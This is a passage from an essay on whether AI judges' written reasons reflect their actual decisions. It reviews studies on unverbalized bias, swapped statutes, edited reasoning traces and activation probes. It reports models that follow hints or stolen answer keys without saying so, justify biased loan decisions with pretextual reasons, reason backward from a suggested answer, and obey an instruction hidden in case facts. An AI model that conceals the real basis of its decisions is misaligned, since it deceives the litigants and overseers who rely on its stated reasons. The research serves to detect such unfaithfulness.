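Reading the answers would therefore add almost no mentions to those already found in the traces, and someone who had only the answers would miss most of them. In the deposit case, the landlord would see only the opinion, which might discuss just the deadline even if the trace mentions that the tenant is a teacher with a funeral to pay for.

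These figures are rough, though, because they rest on keywords. Some of the words on Young's lists, such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", could easily appear in an ordinary discussion of a science question, and traces have more chances to contain one by accident because they are much longer than answers. The prompt also told the models to "select exactly one answer", so some final answers may have been little more than a letter. A judge writing a full opinion has far more room to mention a cue, so the 28.6% figure should not be taken as an estimate for legal opinions. Some of the differences between models may also reflect how much each one writes after its trace.

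Where a model mentioned the hint also depended on the type of hint. When a model followed the professor, it mentioned him in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time. When it followed the stolen key, it mentioned the key in the trace but not in the answer 62.7% of the time. Young proposes that the gap comes from training. If developers reward a model only for its final answer, it may learn to leave suspicious-looking material out of that answer while still using it in the trace. Young did not test this hypothesis.

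### Hiring, loans and admissions

Researchers can only test exam hints they thought of in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. They tested seven models on three tasks that are closer to judging than an exam is: deciding whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 applications) or admit a student (1,500 applications).

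For each task, another language model read 30 of the files and suggested details that might affect the decisions, such as an applicant's gender or how formally he writes. It then wrote two versions of each file, one that brought out the detail and one that removed or reversed it. A further model discarded details whose two versions differed in other ways. The model under test decided both versions, on successively larger batches of files. The program dropped any detail that this model often gave as a reason or that seemed unlikely to affect its decisions.

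If $D^+$ is the set of files that the model accepts only in the version with the detail, and $D^-$ the set that it accepts only in the other version, then the effect over $N$ files is

$$\Delta=\frac{|D^+|-|D^-|}{N}$$

Random changes should go in each direction about equally often, so they tend to cancel out, which is an advantage over counting only the changes toward a hint. The researchers reported a detail as an "unverbalized bias" if the imbalance was statistically significant after correcting for the number of details tested, and if the model cited the detail in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

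In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, explaining that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, explaining that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation cited religion. Drawing different conclusions from the same facts is also on Liu and Li's list of techniques. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which amounts to about 92 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

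Gender affected hiring decisions in five of the seven models, as did names or affiliations associated with Black applicants, and the models' written reasons usually mentioned neither. The effects were mostly between three and five percentage points. Across all three tasks, every effect of gender favored women and every effect of race or ethnicity favored the minority group. The search also found less obvious factors. QwQ-32B favored applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for any language, and two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally.

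To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one model to favor or disfavor certain applicants without mentioning it. The method caught 85% of these planted biases and always got the direction right. It also correctly excluded every bias that they had told the model to state openly.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds much more than the other models did. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In some admissions decisions it counted an applicant's background as a positive, and in some loan decisions it called the background irrelevant. The search found no unverbalized bias for Grok in admissions, but Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the influence was still there. They also acknowledge that their filter sometimes treats a mere mention as a reason. The filter would therefore often miss bias when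 Grok called an applicant's background irrelevant, even if the background had affected the decision.

The method has other limits. It can only find factors that the first model suggests, and the rewritten files may differ in unintended ways. Some of the factors it finds could be legitimate, since a lender may have a good reason to care how carefully someone fills in a form. Because decisions changed in both directions, the result applies to a set of files and doesn't identify which applicants got a loan because of their religion.

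Even so, these effects should concern courts. If an irrelevant detail shifted an AI judge's rulings by four percentage points, the judge would still rule the same way with or without it in the great majority of cases, and its opinions would look normal. Someone would have to change the detail in hundreds of case files to detect the shift.

### Sentencing in criminal cases

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested legally irrelevant facts on a larger scale. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one sentence at a time, so that a defendant became a woman, had no savings, or went on trial before a higher court. They varied 65 factors, including the judge's religion and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where Chinese law makes the factor relevant to the crime, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case. They then had 16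 models sentence the defendants.

Changing an irrelevant fact changed the output in over 15% of the documents, or around 18% (the paper gives both figures). Some of these changes are probably due to chance, so the researchers also tested whether each fact consistently made sentences harsher or lighter. At the setting with the least randomness, 14 of 15 models showed more of these consistent effects than chance would explain. Where the defendant's gender mattered, women generally received lighter sentences, as earlier research had found with human decision-makers. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models.

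The level of the court was also among the most influential factors. The researchers suggest that, because higher courts usually hear more serious cases, a model trained on their judgments could learn to associate those courts with harsher punishment. Models that gave sentences closer to the real ones also tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned more of the patterns in real judgments, including the bad ones.

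Hu and colleagues asked the models to answer "without any extra explanations" and to return only the crime, the verdict, and the type and length of the sentence, so there were no written reasons to examine. The study is good evidence that irrelevant facts can change an AI judge's sentence, but not evidence about whether an opinion would mention them. Testing that would require a similar experiment that asks for an opinion, although having to write one might also change the sentences the models impose. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller effects in hiring than an earlier study had found with the same résumés. They say this is consistent with the earlier study's finding that written reasoning reduces bias.

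The models in *LLMs on Trial* were also mostly small or medium-sized, and the newest dates from January 2025. The prison sentences they gave differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so no court would want to use them. A smaller study, Liu's *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), tested newer models and ran each version of a case ten times. (This is not the Liu who experimented on Chinese judges.) In an employment discrimination case, ChatGPT 5 Instant awarded an average of $12.5 million against an ordinary company and $24.8 million against a prestigious one. In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a doctor to about three years and a receptionist to about two.

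These two examples show how hard it is to find a truly irrelevant fact. Employees of a prestigious company may earn more and so lose more when it mistreats them, and a doctor who steals from patients may be abusing a greater trust. A judge could honestly give either reason. It would be a problem if the opinion didn't mention the company's prestige or the doctor's profession at all.

### Writing the evidence down before scoring

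A court might try to prevent unacknowledged influence by making the model record its evidence before it decides. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a version of this with models that graded pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of their experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better than the other. They then added labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program.

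They wanted the graders to be "cue-invariant", meaning that the labels should make no difference. If $r$ is the grader's ranking, $X$ the texts and $C$ the labels, then

$$\Pr(r\mid X,C)=\Pr(r\mid X)$$

They also wanted the explanations to stay the same, in the respects they could measure. Tapwal and colleagues say these stability requirements are necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. The labels could have no effect on a grader's judgment of a summary, and its explanation could still misstate the basis for that judgment.

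The study compared three ways of grading. In the plain version, the model gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the structured version, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, it first wrote notes on each of those criteria, with supporting quotations. It could not change these notes afterward, and had to base its scores, verdict and explanation on them alone.

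The researchers sometimes showed the graders false labels and corrected the labels after the verdict. Plain graders changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 22% for graders with fixed notes. In another test, the researchers padded one of the summaries with repetition. Between 30% and 55% of the plain explanations then echoed the padding, for instance by praising the summary for its detail, compared with 15% to 26% of those based on fixed notes.

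Structured reasoning without fixed notes did worst in that test, with 48% to 70% of explanations echoing the padding. Telling a model to work through the proper headings gave it more places where a bad reason could appear. Opinions also follow headings, so an orderly structure is little reassurance that an opinion's reasons are good.

In the deposit case, the AI judge would have to write down the relevant passages about the move, the keys and the floor, then decide using only those notes. If the notes are its only input, the stated evidence must play at least some part in the ruling. But the published prompt includes the summaries and their labels along with the instruction to use only the notes, so the model may still be able to refer to the summaries and labels when it decides. The labels can also influence the notes. If the file says the tenant is a teacher, the judge might quote her email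 about the keys and leave out the landlord's reply. It would be safer to have one model write the notes from a file with her job removed, and another decide from the notes.

Part of the improvement may also come from ties. Without labels, the plain graders almost never called a pair of equivalent summaries equal, while graders with fixed notes did so 82% to 94% of the time. A tie was the right answer for those summaries, but a court has to decide who gets the deposit. If the evidence is even, it could apply the burden of proof and rule against the tenant. The study does not show whether fixed notes would work as well when a tie has such consequences. It used five small models, tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals.

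### Objections to the cue tests

Zaman and Srivastava's objection, that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint, is stronger if a cue works indirectly. Suppose the tenant's job leads the AI judge to read her email more carefully, and the email then convinces it that she returned the keys on time. The opinion cites the email but not the job. It describes the last step correctly, yet it would fail a faithfulness test that checks only whether the job is mentioned.

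This could explain some of the missing acknowledgments, but it is less convincing for the exam experiments. Young's hints pointed to wrong answers picked at random, so a model that followed one and gave another reason was usually arguing for a wrong answer it had not chosen without the hint. It seems unlikely that so many of these arguments had merits the model had overlooked. In court, the indirect route would still be a problem for the landlord. If the judge reads emails carefully only when the tenant is a teacher, the next tenant, a debt collector, could send the same email and lose.

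Another objection is that exam hints are unlike anything in a case file. An exam hint names a particular answer, and it may be good evidence. If a Stanford professor says the answer is B, choosing B is sensible. The tenant's job doesn't name a winner and has no bearing on the deadline. Loan decisions are closer to court cases, but the models making them were not interpreting a disputed statute or writing for an appeal court. So the exam results should not be read as estimates of how often AI judges would mention an irrelevant cue. The true rates could well be lower, because a detail on page four that makes one side a little more likeable is easier to leave out than a hint that names the answer. Young thinks his more explicit hints may have raised the acknowledgment rates in his study.

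Some researchers also think the gaps matter less than they seem to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Young agrees, because the traces in his data contained much that the answers omitted. This is a good point if the aim is to monitor a model. A developer who wants to know whether a model exploits stolen answer keys can read thousands of traces, and needs only most of them to mention the key. The point applies less to the landlord, who has only one case and doesn't have the trace.

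## Experiments that change the stated ground and check whether the ruling changes

Cue experiments can show that an opinion omits something that affected the ruling, but not whether the grounds it states had any effect. To test that, researchers change a stated ground and run the case again. If the opinion cites a statute as decisive, they replace it with one that requires the opposite result and check whether the ruling changes. If it doesn't, the original statute may not have affected the ruling.

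### The test on the deposit case

The AI judge's opinion for the tenant gives only one ground, that the landlord took forty-one days to send a notice due within thirty. A researcher edits the statute in the file to give landlords sixty days. The notice is now on time, whether the period began when the tenant moved out or when the tenant returned the keys.

To win, though, the landlord still has to show that the tenant damaged the floor and that the repair cost $1,500. If the judge rules for the tenant again, that may be because it found that the scratches were ordinary wear. So the researcher adds a sentence to both versions of the file saying that the parties agree on the damage and its cost. Under the sixty-day statute, the tenant now has no lawful way to win.

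The researcher runs each version 100 times. If the tenant wins 90 times under the thirty-day statute and 15 times under the sixty-day one, the deadline had a large effect on the ruling, as stated in the opinion. If she wins 90 times under the first and 85 under the second, it had little or no effect. The researcher also needs a version that keeps the thirty days but words the statute differently, since a model may change its ruling because of the wording alone. If the tenant wins 85 times under the reworded thirty-day statute too, the drop from 90 to 85 is no evidence that the deadline mattered.

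Even a large drop would not rule out an omission, such as the father's funeral.

### Swapping the authority in legal benchmarks

The researchers behind *Cited but Not Consulted* ran a version of this test on seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to reason step by step, name the statute, precedent or clause it relied on, and finish with a verdict. For each pair of authorities, each model decided thirty cases twice, once with the original authority and once with a substitute, on the same facts. The cases came from four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

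| Benchmark | What the model decides | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether the facts of a human-rights case violate a given article | Article 8 (private and family life) became Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) | 31.0% to 58.6% |
| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to a given area of law | Criminal procedure became economic activity | 30.0% to 76.7% |
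| ContractNLI | Whether a non-disclosure agreement contains a given obligation | Notice of compelled disclosure became a ban on solicitation | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five statements is the holding of a precedent cited in an excerpt | The precedent's name became "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

The ranges run from the least to the most responsive model. The largest model took only the first two tests. The CaseHOLD figures cover at most 24 excerpts per model, because the software found a precedent's name in only 24 of the 30.

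The prompt required the models to name the authority, and they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. The researchers conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it, because models usually name the authority but the effect of swapping it varies widely.

Neither model size nor legal training clearly helped. The 70-billion-parameter model changed 76.7% of its SCOTUS verdicts, the highest figure in the study, but only 40.0% of its ECHR verdicts. A model trained for legal reasoning, which the researchers had to reconstruct from the available files, changed 70.0% and 33.3%, respectively.

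These estimates are imprecise because each is based on thirty cases. Qwen3-14B's 31.0% on ECHR, for example, has a confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%. The results also depend on which authorities are swapped. When the researchers swapped Article 6 for Article 14 instead, all five models changed their verdicts more often, and Gemma-3-12B went from 36.7% to 63.3%. In a separate experiment, the models usually followed an instruction the researchers had hidden in the case facts.

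### What an unchanged verdict means

Each of these swaps replaced a rule with a different rule rather than its opposite. A judge could correctly find no violation of Article 8 and no violation of Article 3, so the ruling shouldn't always change when one replaces the other. The percentages in the table are therefore hard to interpret, because a perfect model would not score 100%.

ContractNLI is the clearest example. The benchmark's answer key gives different answers for the two obligations in only 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time. Every model in the study changed it more often. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict in eight of the 12 contracts where the correct answer differed, but also in five of the 18 where it was the same.

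The CaseHOLD swap removed the name of a precedent but kept the rest of the excerpt and all five possible holdings, so the law did not change. In the deposit case, this would be like deleting the statute's title but keeping the thirty days. A faithful judge should give the same ruling. The researchers acknowledge that the name may have been redundant, and they base their argument mainly on the other three benchmarks.

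Some swaps didn't call for a different verdict, so they also tested cases where the right answer did change, such as those where the court had found a violation of one article but not the other. A model that was always right would change its verdict in every one of these cases. The models changed 21.4% to 53.3% of their verdicts on ECHR, 33.3% to 66.7% on SCOTUS, and 50.0% to 66.7% on ContractNLI, where at most 12 contracts per model qualified for this test.

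This is much better evidence, but it mixes faithfulness with accuracy. If the right answers differ and the verdict stays the same, the model got one of the two questions wrong. It may have considered Article 3 carefully and misapplied it, which would make its opinion mistaken but not unfaithful. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$ on each question and its errors on the two are unrelated. Its verdict changes when it gets both right or both wrong, so

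$$\Pr(\text{verdict changes}) = a^2+(1-a)^2$$

A model that is right 80% of the time would change 68% of its verdicts. When applied to each model's accuracy on the original cases, this formula predicts more changes than the researchers observed for all five models on both ECHR and SCOTUS. The calculation is rough, because accuracy may differ between the two samples and between the two questions. Still, it suggests that the models tended to give the same answer whichever authority they had to apply. They might do this if, for example, they were judging how bad the facts looked, in which case the article they cited would have no effect on the verdict.

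The researchers similarly suspect that a model names the authority as boilerplate and then decides largely from the facts. They also decoded, at the end of every sentence, which verdict each model was leaning toward. On ECHR, the verdict never settled before the model had named the article. This is weak evidence about whether naming the article affected the verdict, because the models nearly always named it in their opening sentence.

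Random variation could also explain the changes. On ECHR, rewording the question while keeping the same article changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so the swaps had an effect beyond the wording. When the researchers substituted a placeholder authority with no legal standing, two of the five models changed their verdicts more often than they did for Article 3. The researchers treat this as a sign of instability and call the problem "unresolved". But Article 8 had been violated in half of the cases, and a model that sensibly finds no violation of a non-existent law should change its verdict in all of those, so Qwen3-14B's change rate of 51.7% could be close to perfect behavior.

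The study didn't test whether the models relied on remembered law. All the articles were real, and the models' training data probably included a good deal about them. In the deposit case, an AI judge trained on many thirty-day statutes might overlook the edit and apply thirty days again. The tenant would still win, and the test would wrongly indicate that the deadline didn't affect the ruling, even though the remembered deadline decided the case. The second opinion might reveal this if it still refers to thirty days.

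A better test would use an invented law, with its full text in the file, in two versions that resolve the same question in opposite ways. The war-crimes appeal GPT-4o decided comes closer to this because its two precedents resolved the same question in opposite ways, but the briefs changed with them.

### Editing the reasoning itself

Researchers can also change the reasoning trace and leave the case alone. This approach goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who worked almost entirely with multiple-choice questions and a model with 175 billion parameters. The traces were short, about four sentences on average. The researchers altered them in four ways:

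- They cut the trace off partway and made the model answer immediately.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the trace and let the model continue.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots.

If the answer stays the same when most of the trace is removed, the model had probably reached it already, and the removed part may be post-hoc rationalization. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions.

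The inserted mistakes gave similar results. In one algebra problem, the researchers changed a figure in the model's written reasoning from 24% to 20%. The model was clearly using that reasoning, because it carried the error through, calculated 6%, found that 6% wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%.

A trace can affect answers without making them much more accurate. On logic questions from China's civil service exam, cutting the trace had the second-largest effect on answers of the eight tasks, but reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. This is a concern for law, where people often value written reasons because they expect them to improve the decision.

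The dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the models were not using the extra text merely as time for hidden calculation. Rewording the text made little difference, so the benefit didn't seem to come from information hidden in the choice of words.

Lanham and colleagues also found that a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, models relied on their reasoning less when they were larger or the sums were easier. This is plausibly because a capable model already knows the answer to an easy question. If this carries over to law, the written reasoning would affect the ruling least in routine cases, which courts seem most likely to hand to a machine. The researchers suggest choosing a less capable model when faithful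 reasoning matters, but a court might reasonably not want a judge that makes more mistakes.

They are careful about what the tests can establish. Reasons that influenced a decision can still misdescribe it, and without some other way to see how the model works, each test can only rule out one kind of failure. Zaman and Srivastava describe a stricter use of the dots, in which a trace counts as unfaithful whenever replacing it with "..." leaves the answer unchanged. If $\hat y$ is the original answer and $\hat y_{\text{corr}}$ the answer after the replacement, the score is

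$$\mathcal{F}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y_{\text{corr}}\neq \hat y\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat y_{\text{corr}}=\hat y\end{cases}$$

A model that can decide an easy deposit case without writing a reasoning trace scores zero on this measure, even if the trace it does write accurately states the rule it applied.

Newer reasoning models complicate matters further because they check their own work. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model had solved. The researchers interrupted each reasoning trace at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inventing a mathematical fact or pasting in a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own trace eight times after each change, which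 produced about 2.9 million traces.

The models usually recovered and reached the right answer. After reading the invented fact, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in undisturbed traces. The share jumped after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after the researchers inserted five wrong steps in a row.

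A model whose answer doesn't change may therefore have read its trace, noticed the error and corrected it, rather than ignored the trace. In the deposit case, a researcher could change "thirty days" to "sixty days" in the trace while the statute in the file still says thirty. A good judge would notice the discrepancy and still rule for the tenant, and it would be a mistake to score that ruling as evidence that the judge ignored its trace.

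Rewording the trace had the most consistent effect on accuracy, even though it kept the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, often with much shorter traces, and made more mistakes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording had almost no effect. Wording seems to matter more for models that rely on the trace to correct themselves. A judge's final opinion normally leaves out phrases like "wait" and "let me check", so it may omit the parts of the reasoning that prevented an error.

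A trace can also repeat the same point several times. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or rewriting a single step rarely mattered, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the other steps. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sets conditions for a useful edit. The inserted step should connect to the existing reasoning, be able to influence later steps, and point to a different conclusion.

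The problems that von Recum and colleagues used all had a known right answer that the model could return to. A disputed legal question may not have one, so an AI judge could be easier to mislead. Editing a trace also requires access to it, which a court using a commercial service may not have, but anyone who can submit a file can change the statute in it.

### Rulings with several sufficient grounds

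As noted earlier, a ground can seem idle when another would have produced the same ruling. Suppose that the landlord's notice was late and that the scratches were also ordinary wear, either of which would be enough for the tenant to win. Changing one at a time gives the same results as if the judge merely felt sorry for her, so the researcher also needs a version that changes both:

| What determines the ruling | Late notice, ordinary wear | Timely notice, ordinary wear | Late notice, real damage | Timely notice, real damage |
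|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline alone | Tenant | Landlord | Tenant | Landlord |
| Either ground | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Landlord |
| Sympathy for the tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |

Testing every combination of two grounds takes four versions of the case file, and five grounds take 32, with each version run many times. This is tedious but possible when the judge is a model. The opinion may also leave out some of the grounds, which is a harder problem because experimenters then don't know which versions to write.

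A partial solution is to test whether each stated ground is necessary and whether it is sufficient. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) call a factor necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing other changeable information would preserve the output. They tested both on invented cases in which models recommended advisors to clients or judged whether prompts were harmful. In the deposit case, the late notice would not be necessary, but it would be sufficient if the tenant still won after someone removed the funeral, her job and the ordinary wear from the file. A judge that always ruled for tenants would also pass that test, so a researcher would have to check whether the ruling changes when both grounds are removed.

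Sufficient grounds don't have to be legal ones. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a program that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They used two techniques to pick out the fragments of a case file that seemed to drive each prediction. If $p(\hat y\mid x)$ is the program's confidence in its prediction from the whole file, $R$ the chosen fragments and $x_{\setminus R}$ the file without them, the basic scores are

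$$\text{Suff}=1-\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid R)\big)$$

$$\text{Comp}=\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{\setminus R})\big)$$

The first score is high if the program stays confident when given only the fragments, and the second is high if its confidence drops when they are removed. The fragments scored well but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave. They may be faithful but implausible reasons, though the expert comparison covered only ten cases.

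A losing party who fixes the stated defect may still lose. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in, and either fact bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, explained the denial by citing only the assets. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but if the family reapplied with assets under the limit, it would be denied again because of the home.

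Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. Each reason for a denial is a smallest set of facts that is enough to deny the request by itself. If $\Delta$ is the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of all such reasons, then

$$\text{the explanation is recourse-valid}\iff \Delta\cap R\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every } R\in\mathcal{R}$$

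The explanation has to cite at least one fact from every reason. The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}, which share no facts, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails.

The experiment used seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. A fixed program made the decisions, so Arunkumar could calculate all the reasons exactly, and 20 language models only had to explain the decisions. In six of the seven rule sets, 95% to 100% of denials with at least two reasons would have stood if the applicant had resolved only one of them. These percentages give every possible combination of facts equal weight, so they don't show how often real applicants are in this position.

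On denials with several reasons, models with 8 to 21 billion parameters gave recourse-valid explanations 23% to 70% of the time, and the strongest commercial models did so 92% to 99% of the time. With four or more reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%. The test is lenient, because an explanation counts as valid if some change to the cited facts would reverse the denial, even if it doesn't tell the person which change to make.

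Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't catch the failure. Arunkumar asked three language models to rate whether the reasons in each explanation were correct, and they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least four points out of five. On that question, one of the three, GPT-6 Luna, could barely distinguish the explanations that worked from those that didn't. When he asked instead whether acting on the explanation would succeed, it rated a working explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time. A panel applying Volokh's persuasion standard could miss the same failure, since an opinion that gives one sound ground may be entirely persuasive.

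The result carries over to courts, except that no fixed program lists all the grounds on which an AI judge would have ruled for the tenant. The landlord is still in a similar position to the family. Even if he wins his appeal on the deadline, the judge can rule against him again because the scratches were ordinary wear. Both grounds are lawful and the first opinion was accurate, but the appeal could never have got him the money.

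Human judges often deal with this by giving alternative grounds, such as "the notice was late, and in any event the damage was ordinary wear". A court could require an AI judge to do the same and to say which grounds would be enough by themselves. Someone could then check that claim with the four versions of the file. Arunkumar found that telling models to name every rule behind a denial helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The instruction also made explanations longer, and for most of the smaller models it increased the share of cited facts that had nothing to do with the denial.

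## Measurements inside the model while it writes its reasons

In the experiments so far, researchers change the file or the trace and see how the model rules, without examining its internals. Anyone who has the model's weights can also record its computation as it runs and alter it partway through.

### Reading activations and changing them

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. People can't interpret these lists by reading them, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the numbers. To test whether an AI judge has settled on a winner before it writes its opinion, a researcher could run it on a thousand deposit disputes, save the activations from just before the first word of each opinion, and train a probe to predict who wins.

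Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, built a very simple probe for yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations from questions that a model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations for a new question line up with $w$, the more the probe expects a "yes". The same $w$ can also serve for an intervention, which changes the activations $x$ while the model is running and leaves the question alone:

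$$\tilde{x}=x+\alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". If these pushes flip the answer more often than equally large pushes in random directions, then whatever $w$ represents affects the answer.

Only an intervention supports a claim about cause, because a model can hold information it doesn't use. The deposit file says the tenant teaches in a primary school, so a probe could probably read her job from the activations even if her job had no effect on the ruling.

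In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) had a model continue a Spanish passage and, separately, name a famous author who wrote in the same language. They could read the word "Spanish" from the model's activations in both tasks. When they replaced the internal representation of Spanish with that of French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Reading the activations alone could not have shown that the swap would affect only the choice of author.

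### Answers that come before the reasons

Cox and colleagues tested five small models on four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They scored their probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Before the models had written any reasoning, the AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. Reasoning first raised one model's accuracy on that task from 65% to 90%.

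Pushing along $w$ then flipped more than half of the answers. Random pushes flipped up to about half, as one would expect if a large enough disturbance leaves a model guessing between two options. The difference between pushes along $w$ and random pushes was clearest in the larger models.

Cox and colleagues conclude that models often commit to an answer before they reason. The probes support this better than the pushes do, because the researchers pushed at every token the model wrote, so the reasoning could never run undisturbed and correct the early answer. A closer test would push only once, just before the first word.

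The pushed models sometimes invented false facts to support the new answer, and sometimes drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true facts. An AI judge pushed to rule for the landlord might invent an email about the keys, or find that the notice was late and still rule for him. A careful reader could catch either mistake. But the judge could also decide that the thirty days began when the tenant returned the keys, and no reader would see anything wrong.

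Cox and colleagues had some success reading a reasoning model's answer early but little success changing it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in each trace, they compared a probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when they made it stop and choose. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and report whether it had reached an answer. They call a trace performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

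The results depended on how hard the questions were. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe was highly accurate from the start and Gemini caught up only later. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, both started much lower and improved at more similar rates. The researchers measured the difference between the two rates, where zero means they were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces were still somewhat performative on the harder questions.

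In one of the easy questions, about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. A routine deposit case where the landlord has plainly missed a deadline may be more like this question than like a graduate chemistry question.

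However, a capable model may see the right answer to an easy question at once and also reach it by sound reasoning. The probe's finding of early confidence therefore cannot distinguish reasoning that really checked the answer from reasoning written only for show.

The traces contained some evidence of real uncertainty. In traces where the probe's reading stayed above 90% throughout, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered about half as often per step as in its other traces. Boppana and colleagues take this to mean that the backtracking and reconsidering are usually genuine. But they found that the model's written reconsiderations did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's reading.

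### Predicting whether a hint will decide the answer

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint toward each option. When a model chose the hinted option, they checked whether it had also chosen that option without the hint. They kept only traces in which a keyword search found no mention of the hint.

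This distinction matters to the landlord. Two opinions may both discuss only the deadline, even though only one of the judges would have ruled differently if the tenant had a different job.

A probe applied to activations from before any reasoning distinguished the two kinds of case about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace and the answer. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano. In a harder version of the early test, the probe also had to identify cases where the model would reject the hint, and its AUC ranged from 65% to 82%.

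The probes had a slight advantage in this comparison because GPT-5-nano is a small model, the filter had removed the traces that would have been easiest for it to judge, and the probes had learned from thousands of labeled examples. Still, the activations contained a usable sign of the hint's influence before the model started writing its justification.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how accurately a probe could identify the option the hint favored. In one model, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. That may be right, but probes could also identify the hinted option when the model didn't choose it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on cause the behavior.

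### Working backwards from the answer

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study gives a more detailed view of a single case, the cosine problem mentioned at the start. A circuit study traces which internal features contribute to which others on the way to an output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened. The prompt suggested that the answer was 4, and the model wrote out a derivation in which the cosine was 0.8 and the result was 4. But the trace of its internal features showed that the model had started from the suggested 4 and produced 0.8 because that value would lead to it.

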